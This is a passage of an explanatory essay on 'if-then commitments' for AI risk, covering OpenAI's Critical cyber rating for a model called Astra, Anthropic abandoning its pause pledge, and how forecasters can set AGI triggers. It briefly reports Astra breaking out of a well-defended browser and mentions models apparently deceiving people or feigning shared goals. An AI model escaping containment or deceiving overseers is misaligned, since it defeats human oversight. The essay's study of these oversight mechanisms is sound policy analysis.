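People can prepare by choosing a trigger in advance, meaning a measurable condition, and deciding what they will do if an AI meets it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, calls these promises "if-then commitments" in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must delay releasing or developing it until certain protections are in place.

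His main example is a model that can advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model's advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%, the developer could release the model only in a form that would reliably refuse to help. The developer would also have to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

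The commitment is attractive because people can support it without agreeing about when the danger will come. It will soon force developers to add protections if such a model arrives next year, and it will require little more than some tests if the model never exists. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six abilities that might warrant such a commitment.

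It is hard to measure whether a model has reached the trigger. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask ordinary people to make and release a weapon with the model's help. Researchers could instead have volunteers practise similar laboratory work with harmless materials, but that is slow and expensive, so they mostly ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is probably no use to a would-be attacker, but one that does well might still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

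### What OpenAI did at its own threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a goal. OpenAI wrote that it would then "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards such a model needs.

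On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), less than four weeks after the first announcement.

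The trigger had some effect. OpenAI disclosed the problem before it was sure there was one, and it took precautions with real drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by whatever it monitors. The company also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

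But OpenAI didn't stop all development of Astra. By 18 August, some training and testing met the new requirements and was going ahead, while much of the rest was still on hold. This may have complied with the framework, because OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided when it had done so. It restarted its largest training run four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

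The trigger's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI links its two-week training pause to the attack, which did not involve Astra. Without the attack, the same trigger might have led to a milder response.

The tests didn't settle the matter by themselves either. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Experts also watched Astra break out of a well-defended browser. These results are much better evidence than a feeling, but somebody still had to judge whether they amounted to "many" well-defended systems.

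OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is more relevant to how close AGI is than a Critical rating in cybersecurity, which is weak evidence. A model meets the threshold if it can do AI research at a superhuman level, or if for several months it makes a generation's worth of improvement take a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A forecaster could treat this as a sign that AGI is near, but if it takes several months to confirm, much of the warning time may have passed.

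### Why Anthropic dropped its pause

Anthropic gave up its pause pledge in February 2026, partly because of competition and partly because the pledge's triggers had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than the company expected.

The clearest case was biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections as a precaution. Karnofsky, who had joined the company and led the rewriting of its policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence of high risk. A company may protect its own models under this kind of uncertainty, but rivals and governments are unlikely to act on it.

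Williams and Freund describe a further problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If a company must take very costly measures once it declares that a threshold has been crossed, it has a reason not to declare it. The people best placed to judge whether the threshold has been crossed therefore have the most to lose from saying so.

They also point out that the pledge always had an exception: a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They disliked the change at first, but came to think that dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and relying on the footnote. Mowshowitz, who sees the change as giving up on hard commitments, agrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking a promise openly is better than breaking it silently later.

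Others had taken the pledge more seriously. One person who replied to Karnofsky said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He argued that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answered that he never meant companies to pause voluntarily for long, and had always intended the pledges to try out rules that governments could later enforce. His 2024 paper supports this, since he included escape clauses and warned that voluntary promises won't stop companies racing for large profits.

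A company that writes its own triggers can still change them when they become inconvenient, whereas Grace's fire alarm works partly because the people in the building can't change the rules when it rings. The company may have good reasons for the change, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether it does.

Anthropic's less demanding triggers worked better. Karnofsky believes that without the policy the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work needed cooperation from many busy teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared target. But he saw no way to meet the next level of security within two years without holding back development, possibly for years. On this evidence, companies keep to a trigger when the response is difficult but doesn't require a long delay to development.

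One of the triggers Anthropic removed from its policy would have been useful to anyone watching for AGI. It applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Williams and Freund report that the new policy keeps only a later trigger, for a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. METR's November estimate of the speed-up from AI was already close to that.

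Without written triggers, people forget what they would once have found alarming. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers rules someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. It argues that models have now done, or nearly done, these things, and that companies should honour the rules they would have written. But nobody can know what those rules would have been, and in hindsight it is easy to choose conditions that have already been met.

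### Rules for a forecaster

A forecaster can avoid that problem by writing down in advance what would change her estimate, and by how much. Suppose she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within two years. She also sees a 20% chance that an AI will run a small research project unaided by next summer, and decides that such a success would raise her AGI estimate to 30%. By conservation of expected evidence, she must then lower that estimate to 5% if no AI succeeds. If she is unwilling to write down the 5%, she should give a success less weight when it happens.

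She should also say who will judge the result and which test they will use, since Anthropic ran into trouble over this. The test needs enough hard tasks to keep measuring progress as models improve, or it will fail as METR's did when its hard tasks ran out. She can note next to each trigger how much warning it would give. A sign that comes a year before AGI may greatly improve her forecast but come too late for a preparation that takes four years.

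When someone has a strong feeling that AGI is close, or that it is far away, they can ask how likely they would be to feel that way if the opposite were true. Their own records will help more than their memory. If their notes show that they felt AGI was close in six of the last ten years, and it didn't arrive within two years of any of them, having the feeling again is very weak evidence that AGI is close.

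Finally, she should keep a wide range of dates. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2060. She can still plan with a range this wide. She could make sure the most urgent protections are ready by 2028, start some of the research that will take twenty years, and keep paying into her pension.
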